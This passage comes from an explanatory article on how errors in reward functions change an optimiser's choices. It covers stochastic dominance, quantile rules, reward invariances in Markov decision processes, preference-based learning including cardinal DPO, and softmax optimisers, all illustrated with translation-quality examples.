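Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove the second part with a step function that gives 1 to everything above a certain level and 0 to everything else. The step function creates ties, but a very slight upward slope removes them without changing the result.

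Suppose L gives Poor, Fair and Good with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and M gives them with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. L has an 80% chance of at least Fair, against 60% for M, and a 50% chance of Good, against 40%. L therefore dominates M. Its expected value is higher than M's by 1.6 under the true utility, 1.36 under the convex proxy and about 1.78 under the concave proxy. An evaluator who knew only the ranking of outcomes could be sure that L was the right choice, although on any particular occasion L might yield Poor and M might yield Good.

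If one lottery dominates every alternative, no purely cardinal error can change the choice, but often no lottery does. For any p between 0 and 1, neither Fair for certain nor the gamble dominates the other, because Fair for certain is more likely to reach at least Fair and the gamble is more likely to reach Good. A large lead in expected utility doesn't give the same protection. At p = 0.9 the gamble has an expected utility of 9 and Fair has 6, but a proxy that scored Fair at 9.5 would still reverse the choice.

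The test is useful even when no lottery passes it. An exact maximiser of an order-preserving proxy will never choose a lottery that another available lottery dominates, so an evaluator needs to examine only the undominated ones. If the remaining lotteries are nearly equal in true utility, cardinal errors can do little harm. If one of them has a small chance of disaster, the evaluator needs to check how the proxy scores that disaster.

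### Choosing by the median or the worst case

An optimiser can avoid cardinal errors altogether by not averaging. In *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Manski (1986) studies decision-makers who choose the lottery with the highest median utility, or the highest value at some other *quantile*. The 0.1 quantile, for instance, is the level that marks off the worst tenth of results. An increasing transformation moves every result but leaves their order alone, so the result in the middle stays in the middle:

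median of h(u) = h(median of u).

The lottery with the highest median under u therefore also has the highest median under every order-preserving proxy. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, points out that two familiar rules also maximise a quantile. Choosing the option with the best worst case maximises the lowest quantile, and choosing the option with the best possible result maximises the highest.

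All these rules are immune to purely cardinal errors, but they also ignore correct information about the gaps. At p = 0.55 the gamble's median result is Good, so a median maximiser gambles under true utility and under both proxies. The gamble is worth 5.5 and Fair is worth 6, so the maximiser loses 0.5 in expectation. If Fair were worth 9.9, it would still gamble and would lose 4.4 in expectation.

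In this choice, a median maximiser behaves as if Fair's indifference probability were always 0.5. A worst-case maximiser behaves as if it were 1 and rejects even a 99% chance of Good, losing 3.9. Rostek repeats a common criticism of the worst-case rule, that people who followed it would never drive or invest. A best-case maximiser behaves as if the indifference probability were 0 and accepts a 1% chance of Good, losing 5.9.

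Maximising the 0.4 quantile happens to give the right threshold for Fair, 0.6. But we would need to know Fair's true utility to pick that quantile, and that is the cardinal information we were trying to do without. The same quantile also wouldn't work for outcomes with other utilities. For an outcome worth 8, the threshold should be 0.8, but the 0.4 quantile still puts it at 0.6. If p is 0.7, an optimiser using this rule would choose a gamble worth 7 over a certain 8.

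The same weakness is clearer when the bad outcome is a disaster. A median maximiser would use the new translation program even if the program had a 49% chance of killing a patient, because the median result would still be Good. The regret would be about 4,900.

*One axiom to rule them all* (Fadina, Liu and Wang, 2022) describes Value-at-Risk, a quantile of a bank's possible losses, as the dominant measure of risk in banking and insurance over the previous two decades. Suppose a bank lends £100 to one borrower who has a 4% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. Its Value-at-Risk at the 95% level is zero, because the chance of a default is below 5%. If the bank instead lends £50 each to two such borrowers, independent of each other, the chance that at least one defaults is 7.8%, and the Value-at-Risk rises to £50. The measure makes spreading the money look riskier, although spreading it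 cuts the chance of losing everything from 4% to 0.16%. The recent Basel Accords, which are international banking rules, include a proposal to replace Value-at-Risk with Expected Shortfall, which averages the worst losses and so takes their size into account.

Quantile rules can also rank a gamble equal to one that dominates it, though Manski shows that they never rank it strictly higher. If one gamble gives Good with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.9, the second is better, but both have a median of Good. A tie-breaking rule, such as comparing other quantiles in turn, can fix this without using the size of any gap.

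Someone who wants immunity from every cardinal error has few alternatives to quantiles. Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, showed that quantiles are the only measures that respect dominance, change in step with any increasing transformation and meet a technical continuity condition. Fadina and colleagues prove a similar result for preferences. Suppose a person judges lotteries only by the probabilities of their outcomes, can find a guaranteed outcome equivalent to each lottery, and never changes a ranking when a continuous rescaling raises or flattens the scores without reversing their order. Then the person must maximise a quantile, minimise one, or be indifferent among all lotteries.

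Manski also considers a rule that maximises the chance of meeting a chosen target. It too uses only ranks, but its choice depends heavily on the target. The rule always selects the certain Fair outcome if the target is at least Fair, and always selects the gamble if the target is anything better than Fair.

### Why median choice breaks independence

Median choice doesn't maximise expected utility, so it must violate at least one of the four axioms, and the example of the two programs shows that it violates independence. At p = 0.55 the median maximiser prefers the new program to the old one. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the client will reject the agency's work whatever its quality, and that a rejection counts as Poor. The old program then gives Fair with probability 0.8, so its median is still Fair. The new one gives Good with probability 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44, so its median falls to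 Poor. The median maximiser now prefers the old program, although the risk of rejection is the same for both.

Expected utility falls from 6 to 4.8 for the old program and from 5.5 to 4.4 for the new one, so the order doesn't change. The reversal also makes it hard for the median maximiser to plan. Before hearing from the client, it would plan to use the old program. If it then learned that the client would accept the work, it would switch to the new one, even though the plan only mattered if the client accepted.

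Whether this is irrational depends on what the person who set the task cares about. Manski regards expected utility as one reasonable model among several and doesn't argue that quantile rules are better. Rostek recommends them where outcomes have a natural order but no natural scale, as with school grades, careers or online ratings. If someone cares only about the typical result, an optimiser needs only the ranking. But Rostek warns against these rules where the spread of outcomes matters, which includes most decisions with a risk of disaster.

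Rank-only rules can have another advantage when the scores come from people who want to influence the result. Rostek imagines a government that asks citizens how dense a new road network should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it uses the average answer, people exaggerate to pull it towards their own preference. With 11 citizens whose preferences are spread evenly over the scale, everyone who wants more than about 0.55 answers 1, and everyone who wants less than about 0.45 answers 0. If the government uses the median, nobody gains by exaggerating. In Rostek's simulations, the median led to higher expected welfare than the average for groups of every size, even though the government wanted to maximise total welfare, for which the average of people's true preferences would have been ideal.

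### Is expected utility itself only ordinal?

Some economists object that von Neumann and Morgenstern never measured anything beyond an order. A post on the economics site Econlib quotes William Baumol, who wrote in 1958 that their index "turns out to be just an ordinal measure". The objection has some merit. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern* explains that they began with preferences among lotteries and deduced preferences among outcomes from those. The utility function summarises an order of lotteries, and according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, expected utility represents that order in the usual ordinal sense.

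To choose correctly among gambles, a proxy needs only to rank the lotteries correctly, but ranking their outcomes correctly doesn't guarantee this. At p = 0.5, the gamble has an expected utility of 5 and Fair has 6. If we cube these expected utilities, we get 125 and 216, so Fair still wins. Any increasing transformation of the expected utilities preserves the choice, and in that sense expected utility is ordinal. But if we cube the utilities of the outcomes before averaging, the gamble scores 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 and Fair scores 216, so the gamble wins. Errors in a reward function are like this second transformation, because a reward function assigns numbers to outcomes and the optimiser averages them afterwards.

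A correct ranking of all lotteries would be enough for an exact maximiser, but it would already contain the cardinal information. It would rank Fair higher than every gamble with p < 0.6 and lower than every gamble with p > 0.6, which determines Fair's utility exactly. The convex proxy ranks every outcome correctly but not every lottery, because it ranks the gamble with p = 0.5 higher than Fair.

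According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, we can treat utilities as basic and use them to work out what to prefer, or treat preferences as basic and derive utilities from them. The dispute over the word "ordinal" is largely about which approach to take. It doesn't affect the size of the error in a proxy, because an indifference probability of 0.36 instead of 0.6 leads to the same wrong choices under both.

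The comparative AI proposed on LessWrong, which can only say which of two options is better, could therefore handle risk if it compared gambles as well as outcomes. We could even work out from its answers the utilities that it doesn't explicitly use. It prefers Fair to a 50% chance of Good, but prefers a 75% chance of Good to Fair, so Fair's utility lies between 0.5 and 0.75. A third question, about a 62.5% chance of Good, narrows the range to 0.5 to 0.625. Ten such questions determine Fair's utility to within about 0.001. If we asked it to compare only outcomes that were certain, as people usually do when they compare two replies from a language model, we would learn only that Fair lies between Poor and Good, however many questions we asked.

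## Rewards summed over steps or averaged over tasks: checking whole plans

When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of rewards matter because the optimiser has to average over the possible outcomes. Many tasks also give rewards at several steps, and an optimiser that adds them up can choose the wrong plan even when every outcome is certain and the proxy ranks the individual rewards correctly.

Suppose plan one earns 3 on each of two steps, for a total of 6. Plan two earns 1 and then 5.5, for a total of 6.5, so it is better. A proxy replaces each step's reward r with ln(1 + r). This is an increasing transformation, so 1, 3 and 5.5 keep their order. But plan one now scores ln 4 + ln 4 ≈ 2.77 and plan two scores ln 2 + ln 6.5 ≈ 2.56. An exact maximiser of the proxy chooses plan one, and the regret is 0.5.

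The outcome here is the whole plan, so a purely cardinal error about steps has become an ordinal error about outcomes. The logarithm shrinks large rewards more than small ones, so it favours steady plans over plans with one big payoff. A convex distortion does the opposite. Two Fair translations are worth 12 and a Good one plus a Poor one are worth 10, but the convex proxy scores them 7.2 and 10, which reverses their order.

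Few transformations of step rewards preserve the ranking of all plans. Two steps worth r each have the same total as steps worth r − d and r + d. To preserve all such ties, a transformation f must satisfy f(r − d) + f(r + d) = 2f(r), and the only increasing functions that do so for every r and d are straight lines, f(r) = a·r + b with a > 0. A nonzero b is safe only if all the plans have the same number of steps. If one plan earns 5 and stops while another earns 2 + 2, the first is better by 1. Adding 2 to every step makes the totals 7 and 8, so the longer plan now ranks higher.

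### Markov decision processes

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state that depends only on the current state and action. Each move from state s to state s′ by action a earns a reward R(s, a, s′). A complete sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*, and its *return* is the discounted sum of its rewards:

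G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A best policy is one with the highest expected return.

In the usual version, the process never ends. Finite plans fit into it if they lead to a terminal state that gives a reward of 0 forever, and *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) cites the textbook result that any finite problem can be written this way. Without terminal states, adding b to every reward adds b/(1 − γ) to every return, which affects all policies equally. This is why a positive affine transformation of the rewards doesn't change the set of best policies, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes.

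### Changes that leave the best policies alone

Changes other than positive affine transformations can also be harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which changes to a reward preserve the set of best policies in a given environment. Some of these changes completely scramble the ranking of steps by reward.

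*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The optimiser collects the new state's potential when it arrives and pays it back when it leaves:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = 0 in terminal states.

Suppose plan one passes through state A between its two steps and plan two passes through state B. Let the potential be −1 in A, 4 in B and 0 at the start and the end. We can set γ to 1 because both plans end. Plan one's steps now earn 3 − 1 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4, and plan two's steps earn 1 + 4 = 5 and 5.5 − 4 = 1.5.

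| Reward | Plan one | Plan two | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 5.5 = 6.5 | Two |
| ln(1 + r) on each step | 2.77 | 2.56 | One |
| Potential shaping | 2 + 4 = 6 | 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 | Two |

Potential shaping has swapped the best and worst single steps and reversed much of the order, but the totals are the same, so the choice doesn't change. The logarithm changed the choice even though it kept the steps in order. An evaluator therefore can't judge a proxy by checking how it ranks single steps.

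When the shaped rewards are summed, every potential cancels except the first state's, so G′ = G − Φ(first state). A policy doesn't affect where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount and preserves the whole ranking of policies. It is essential that each bonus is later subtracted. If plan one received a bonus of 1 in state A and never lost it, its total would be 7 and the optimiser would choose it.

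*Redistribution over successor states* changes the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps their average the same. Suppose the agency's new translation program produces a Good translation half the time and a Poor one otherwise, so its expected reward is 5. A proxy that scores this program's Good translations at 4 and its Poor ones at 6 also gives an average of 5. The proxy ranks the two results in the wrong order, but the optimiser still correctly prefers the old program, which always earns 6.

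This works only while the probabilities stay the same. If an update raises the chance of a Good translation to 90%, the new program's true value is 9, but its proxy value is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2. The optimiser therefore keeps the old program, with a regret of 3. Skalse and colleagues prove the much stronger result that, wherever an action's probabilities differ between training and use, a reward that redistribution makes equivalent in training can give that action any expected value in use. This problem doesn't arise if rewards depend only on the state and the action, because there is nothing to redistribute.

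Both changes belong to a wider class of *optimality-preserving transformations*. To build one, we give each state any number Ψ(s), which will be its value under the new reward. The new reward R′ must then satisfy

expected value of [R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that were best under the old reward and for no others. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same set of best policies exactly when a transformation of this kind connects them.

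The class is very permissive. If we set every Ψ to 0, each best action must earn 0 on average and every other action can earn any negative amount. A reward that gives −1 for a catastrophe and −5 for a spelling mistake qualifies, as long as neither is ever the best available action. An exact maximiser loses nothing by following it, but a learner that falls short of the best policy may settle on the catastrophe. Because real training often misses the optimum, Skalse and colleagues suggest preserving the ranking of all policies.

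### What comparisons can reveal

Developers often learn a reward from people's comparisons of examples of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues imagine an evaluator who has compared every possible pair of trajectory fragments (stretches of behaviour of any length) without a mistake. They ask which rewards would fit all the answers.

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant never changes an answer, and neither does changing the reward for a step that can't happen. Any other change that leaves every answer the same must keep the rewards for possible single steps in the same order. It must also keep zero rewards at zero, because the evaluator can compare a step with doing nothing. How many such changes exist depends on the environment.

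At one extreme, an environment has a single state and two actions, with rewards 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives a return of 1 + γ, which ties with taking the second action once. This tie fixes the ratio between the rewards, so ordinal answers are enough to recover all the cardinal information. At the other extreme, one move earns a positive reward and everything after it earns 0, so any positive number for that move fits the answers.

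The agency's choice between programs resembles the second case. Each translation earns a single reward of 0, 6 or 10, and then the process ends. The convex proxy keeps the three rewards in order and keeps zero at zero, so it fits every comparison, yet it wrongly ranks the new program higher when the chance of a Good translation is 50%. Even unlimited, error-free comparisons therefore can't rule out a reward with the wrong best policy. Skalse and colleagues conclude that purely ordinal data isn't enough in stochastic environments, where actions have uncertain results.

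In a deterministic environment, the ranking of complete trajectories is enough to determine a best policy, because a best policy follows the highest-ranked trajectory available from each starting state. Comparing plans one and two directly would have revealed the error in the logarithmic proxy, which no comparison of single steps could do.

When outcomes depend on chance, the evaluator has to compare lotteries over trajectories. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, with the return as the utility function, these comparisons determine the return up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Skalse and colleagues work out what this means for step rewards. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant produces the scale factor, and potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state produces the added constant. The only other possible change is to rewards for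 moves that no trajectory can reach.

An evaluator who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't, because the error rate can measure the gap between two returns. Under one common model of noise, the evaluator picks the better of two fragments 73% of the time when their returns differ by 1 and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. Skalse and colleagues show that with unlimited data this determines the reward of every possible move, but only if errors follow the assumed formula. Whitfill and Slocum point out that in practice, preference datasets usually contain just one comparison of each pair of replies, which isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

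### Misjudged rewards and probabilities

People can also misjudge how much a result matters or how likely it is. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) examines when such misjudgements change the best policy. It bases its model of them on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, and uses one function to distort rewards and another to distort probabilities.

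According to the paper's first theorem, the distortion doesn't change the best policy when there is only a single step. The proof assumes that each action's reward is known, so this is the earlier result about certain outcomes. It also assumes that the distortion is strictly increasing, but the paper's definition allows flat stretches, which could create ties as clipping does. The theorem doesn't cover choices such as insurance, where the loss depends on chance. In the paper's example, a premium of 15 protects against a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Going without insurance costs only 10 on average, but according to the theory most people would pay the premium.

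According to the second theorem, the best policy doesn't change over any number of steps if there are only two states. As stated, this conflicts with the example of the two plans, which needs only two states, Home and Away. At Home, staying earns 3 and moving to Away earns 1. At Away, every action earns 5.5. Over two steps, staying at Home earns 3 + 3 = 6 and moving earns 1 + 5.5 = 6.5. The distortion ln(1 + r) meets all the paper's conditions for gains, and every result is certain, so there are no probabilities to misjudge. Yet the distortion switches the best policy from moving to staying. The same switch happens with any discount factor above 0.8.

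The proof resolves the conflict because it assumes that every reward before the last step is zero, a restriction the theorem needs. If only the final state matters and there are two possible final states, the best plan is the one most likely to end in the better state. A strictly increasing distortion of the reward doesn't change which state is better, so it can't change which plan is best.

A third state removes this protection. Lee and colleagues prove in their third theorem that with three states and two steps, misjudged probabilities can change the best policy even when rewards are undistorted. For example, someone who treats a 65% chance of a Good translation as if it were 55% will value the new program at 5.5 instead of 6.5 and wrongly keep the old one. Lee and colleagues conclude that the discrepancy grows with the number of states and steps, but their three theorems show only that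 a discrepancy becomes possible.

More experience may not correct the mistake. Lee and colleagues also show that as a person with distorted perception gathers more data, their estimate of a policy's value approaches the value they perceive, which can remain far from the true value.

### One model, many prompts

A language model can face the same problem even if it answers each prompt in a single step, because one network produces all the replies, and a change that improves some can make others worse.

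Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs in a training run that used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of replies labelled better and worse. Average loss, a measure of error, fell across the 100 test examples they followed, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. A better training procedure might have prevented some of these increases, but the result does show that ordinary training trades performance on some prompts for performance on others.

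Averaging over prompts has the same effect as averaging over random outcomes. Suppose one model gives a Fair reply to every prompt, while another gives Good replies to a share p of prompts and Poor replies to the rest. Their average values match those of the two translation programs, so the convex proxy selects the wrong model when p is between 36% and 60%, even though it ranks the replies to every prompt correctly.

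In the short proof of Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem, two models differ on only two prompts, with model A better on the first and model B better on the second. Two developers agree about which reply to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the first prompt and prefers A overall, while the other cares more about the second and prefers B. Both would label every pair of replies identically, so an algorithm that receives only the labels must treat the two developers alike and can't reliably give both of them the model they prefer.

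The theorem rules out an algorithm that works for every possible set of preferences and models, but it doesn't show that ordinal training usually fails. If improvements on different prompts matter about equally, counting wins is a reasonable guide. Counting wins is riskiest when a few prompts matter far more than the rest, as in the earlier medical error example. Comparing whole models would avoid the problem, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that a person might need weeks to decide which of two models they prefer.

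They also prove which rescalings are safe. Two rewards rank all models in the same way exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a·r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0,

where x is the prompt and y is the reply. The constant b can differ from prompt to prompt, because a model doesn't choose its prompts. The multiplier a must be the same for all of them. Suppose model A gives a Good reply instead of a Fair one to the first prompt, a gain of 4, while model B gives a Fair reply instead of a Poor one to the second, a gain of 6. B is better. If a proxy halves every reward on the second prompt, B's gain shrinks to 3 and A wins. On each prompt taken alone, this proxy is a harmless change of units. Training methods that standardise rewards separately for each prompt can make this mistake.

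### Measuring the gaps with money

Whitfill and Slocum put improvements on a common scale by asking people how much they would pay to receive the better of two replies instead of the worse one. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 answers about replies from existing datasets. One annotator valued a full answer to a question about common data structures at 6.34 more than the error message "#NAME?". When both replies explained the term "nuclear family" but one was more formal and informative, the difference was worth only 0.13.

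The annotators reported that naming an amount took about 6–10% longer than just choosing a reply. They did not have to pay the amounts they named, and they agreed only about 67% of the time on a small shared set of examples. The method also assumes that an extra pound is worth the same however much someone has already spent. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if this holds and the data cover every prompt and every pair of replies, maximising the learned reward always selects the most preferred model available.

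A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which reply won. This suggests that the amounts contain real information, since pure noise would have given no advantage. The result can't show that the amounts measure what matters, because the models were tested against the annotators' own amounts.

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so annotators could judge each model as a whole. A cardinal version of DPO, trained on the amounts, favoured a model the annotator considered at least as good in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. (They add up to more than 100% because annotators sometimes considered both models equally good.)

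Whitfill and Slocum then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated preferences from an existing reward model. The cardinal version achieved a 50% higher average reward than ordinary DPO, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO after 14,000. The gaps in this simulation were known without error, which is the best case for cardinal training. The results with human data were more mixed.

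| Test | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred reply | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The two methods favoured the preferred reply about equally often, but cardinal training did better on important differences and worse on style, as the theory predicts. An AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged importance and sorted substance from style, so those rows don't depend on the annotators' amounts. But the advantages are small, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for them. The results also depended heavily on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a light penalty, cardinal training favoured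 the preferred reply 65% of the time and ordinary DPO 50%, but with a heavy penalty both favoured it only 34% of the time.

### Rankings that no reward can express

Measuring the gaps assumes that some reward function expresses what people want. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) shows that a best policy can exist even when there is no such reward function.

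One of their examples ranks plans with no chance of disaster by expected utility. Plans with some chance of disaster rank below all of these, ordered only by the size of that chance. Suppose the agency's new program usually does better than the old one but has a probability q of killing a patient. Under this ranking, the old program is better for every q above zero. A reward function has to give the death a finite penalty, so the new program wins when q is small enough. A larger penalty lowers that threshold, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

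A best policy still exists. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove this for any ranking of lotteries over finite trajectories that covers every pair of lotteries, is transitive, and is *consistent*. Consistency means that if B is at least as good as A, then mixing each with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never makes A's mixture better than B's. This is weaker than the independence axiom because it allows mixing to turn a strict preference into a tie. For example, one safe plan can rank above another, but the two can become equally bad once each is mixed with the same chance of disaster.

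A developer with such a ranking may still be able to use a reward in practice. If an environment has finitely many states, actions and steps, there is a smallest non-zero chance of disaster among the policies that don't randomise. A large enough penalty then rules out even that chance whenever a safe policy exists. But a penalty that is large enough in one environment can be too small in another.

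Without consistency, even a complete and transitive ranking may have no best policy. In another example from Colaço Carr and colleagues, an action makes a plan worse when we judge the plan from the start, but better when we judge it after a particular first step has happened. The best plan at the start never takes the action, but the best plan after that first step does, so no policy can be best at both points. The median maximiser had a similar problem when planning which translation program to use.

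## Softmax optimisers: working out how reward gaps change their choices

The sizes of reward gaps affect a softmax optimiser's behaviour even in a single choice with no uncertainty, because it gives every option some probability and the gaps determine how much. An exact maximiser in the same situation picks the option with the highest reward, however large or small the gaps are. Language models trained by reinforcement learning are roughly softmax optimisers, because the usual training objective rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving too far from where it started.

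### Where the rule comes from

The simplest softmax optimiser wants a high expected reward but also wants to keep its choices varied. The standard measure of variety is *entropy*, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of option i. Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability, and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 when three options are equally likely. The optimiser chooses the probabilities that maximise

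Σ pᵢrᵢ + (1/β)·H.

We can find the best policy by moving a tiny amount of probability, ε, from option j to option i.

1. The expected reward changes by ε(rᵢ − rⱼ).
2. The entropy changes by ε(ln pⱼ − ln pᵢ). This is positive when i is the rarer option, since the move makes the probabilities more equal.
3. At the best policy no such move can help in either direction, so the two effects cancel: rᵢ − rⱼ = (1/β)(ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ).

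Rearranging gives

ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = β(rᵢ − rⱼ).

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of i against j. The equation holds for every pair, so each probability is proportional to exp(β × reward), which is the softmax rule. No option ends up with zero probability, because entropy rises infinitely steeply as an option's probability increases from zero.

Language models start from an existing policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the usual objective, which is the expected reward minus λ times a penalty for leaving a reference policy π, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/πᵢ). It is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it helps to preserve what the model learned earlier. The same three steps, with λ = 1/β, give

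ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = ln(πᵢ/πⱼ) + β(rᵢ − rⱼ).

The log-odds therefore equal their value under the reference policy plus β times the reward gap. Equivalently, each probability is proportional to πᵢ × exp(βrᵢ). If the reference policy gives every option the same probability, its term cancels, leaving the entropy version.

The reference can change over time. In *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026), a group of agents learn in rounds, and each agent's reference is an average of its neighbours' latest beliefs. Every round adds more reward to the log-probabilities. If there is only one agent and it uses its latest policy as the next reference, t rounds have the same effect as one round with β multiplied by t. A penalty that looks strict in each round can therefore allow a very large change overall.

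### Constants and units

Only the difference rᵢ − rⱼ appears in the formula, so adding the same constant to every reward does not change the policy. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant changes the policy in the same way as multiplying β by that constant.

The true gap between Good and Fair is 4. At β = 0.5 the log-odds are 2, so the optimiser chooses Good e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as Fair. If we score the same outcomes out of 100, the gap becomes 40 and the odds rise to about 485 million to one. If we score them out of 1, the gap is 0.4 and the odds are only 1.2 to one. All three scales carry the same cardinal information in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense, but they lead a softmax optimiser to choose with very different odds.

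A softmax optimiser chooses a lottery, because a policy that mixes outcomes is a gamble even when each outcome is certain. Reward gaps therefore affect its choice, as they do with other gambles. The optimiser also weighs the gamble's expected reward against entropy or KL divergence, which have a fixed scale, so halving every reward leaves the penalty unchanged. A penalty weight copied from another project is meaningless unless the rewards use the same unit.

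The useful quantity for an evaluator is βD, where D is the proxy's largest error minus its smallest. These errors can change the odds between two options by a factor of at most exp(βD). The convex proxy has D = 2.4, so the factor is at most 3.3 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.05 it is at most 1.13, and the distortion hardly matters.

### A distortion that helps

With Poor, Fair and Good all available, no reference policy and β = 0.5, the three reward functions give these results:

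| | True utility | Convex proxy | Concave proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Good and Fair | 4 | 6.4 | 2.25 |
| Odds of Good against Fair | 7.4 | 24.5 | 3.1 |
| Chance of Good | 0.876 | 0.955 | 0.751 |
| Chance of Fair | 0.118 | 0.039 | 0.243 |
| Chance of Poor | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Expected true utility | 9.47 | 9.78 | 8.98 |

Compared with the same optimiser using true utility, the concave proxy lowers expected true utility by about half a point, while the convex proxy raises it by 0.31 and so has negative regret. The softmax optimiser takes something worse than Good about one time in eight, so a distortion that pushes it towards Good can improve its results. An exact maximiser has no such room to improve because it already takes Good every time. To get the same 9.78 with true utility, we would have to raise β to about 0.72.

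Slightly raising an option's score makes the optimiser choose it more often and every other option less often. This raises expected true utility if the option's true utility is above the policy's current average, and lowers it if it is below. When the scores equal true utility, the average is 9.47 and Fair is worth 6, so slightly lowering Fair's score helps. In general, a small error changes expected true utility by β times the covariance between the error and true utility, with each option weighted by how often the policy chooses it.

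An ordinal error can also help, because the rule doesn't depend on the ranking. If the proxy scored Fair at −5, below Poor, the optimiser would choose Good 99.3% of the time and expected true utility would be 9.93.

Whether an error helps also depends on which options are available. Without Good, the choice is between Fair and Poor, and the convex proxy shrinks the gap between them. Expected true utility is then 5.72 when the policy optimises true utility, 5.15 with the convex proxy and 5.88 with the concave one, so the concave proxy now does better than the convex one, the reverse of their order when Good is available. The effect can also reverse when the optimiser is weak. When β is below about 0.04, the policy is close to random and its expected true utility is below Fair's 6, so slightly lowering Fair's score reduces expected true utility.

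Counting only the gain in u also leaves out the reason for having an entropy bonus. The policy optimised for true utility scores 9.47 plus a bonus of 0.80, and its total of 10.27 is by definition the highest possible. The convex proxy's policy totals 10.19 and the concave proxy's totals 10.15. If variety is valuable in itself, or if staying close to the reference policy protects something the reward doesn't measure, both distortions do harm. The convex proxy is an improvement only for someone who cares about nothing but u, and that person could have used a larger β instead.

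### A thousand mediocre options

Suppose there are 1,000 different Fair outcomes and a single Good one. An exact maximiser still chooses Good. The softmax optimiser at β = 0.5 is 7.4 times as likely to choose Good as any particular Fair outcome, but it chooses Good only 0.7% of the time because there are so many Fair ones. Expected true utility falls to 6.03.

For even odds between one Good outcome and n Fair ones, the gap must satisfy

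β × gap = ln n.

With n = 1,000 and β = 0.5, that requires a gap of 13.8. If we instead keep the gaps and strengthen the optimiser, β must reach 1.7 under true utility, 1.1 under the convex proxy and 3.1 under the concave proxy. For a given β, the required gap is proportional to the logarithm of the number of Fair outcomes, so a million outcomes would need twice the gap that a thousand need.

This matters for language models because there are usually far more ways to write a mediocre reply than an excellent one. The effect depends on the total probability that the starting model, or reference policy, gives to mediocre replies, however many of them there are. Suppose that model produces Good 5% of the time, Fair 45% and Poor 50%. Fair starts nine times as likely as Good, and at β = 0.5 the true reward gap multiplies Good's odds against Fair by only 7.4. Fair is therefore still the most common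 result after training, at 53% against 44% for Good. Good's share is 70% under the convex proxy and 25% under the concave one. In this case, two reward models with identical rankings would produce language models with noticeably different typical behaviour.

### Softmax as noisy choice

The rule is older than reinforcement learning. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a version of it in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) to describe how people choose, since they often choose differently when offered the same options twice. Luce assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. It follows that each option has a positive weight and that people choose it with probability proportional to that weight. Writing the weight as exp(β × reward) gives the softmax rule.

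*Random utility* models also lead to this formula. In these models, a person always takes the option that seems best at the moment, but each option's apparent value includes random noise. If the noise is independent for each option and follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail) with scale 1/β, the choice probabilities are exactly softmax. At β = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.6, so a gap of 4 usually decides the choice, while a gap of 0.4 hardly affects it.

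This also explains the thousand Fair outcomes. Each one gets its own draw of noise, so at least one of them is likely to look very good. The highest apparent value among n equal options is distributed like that of a single option whose reward is (ln n)/β higher. Here that reward is 6 + 13.8 = 19.8, well above Good's 10. This is the optimiser's curse again, with the noise in the choice instead of in the estimates.

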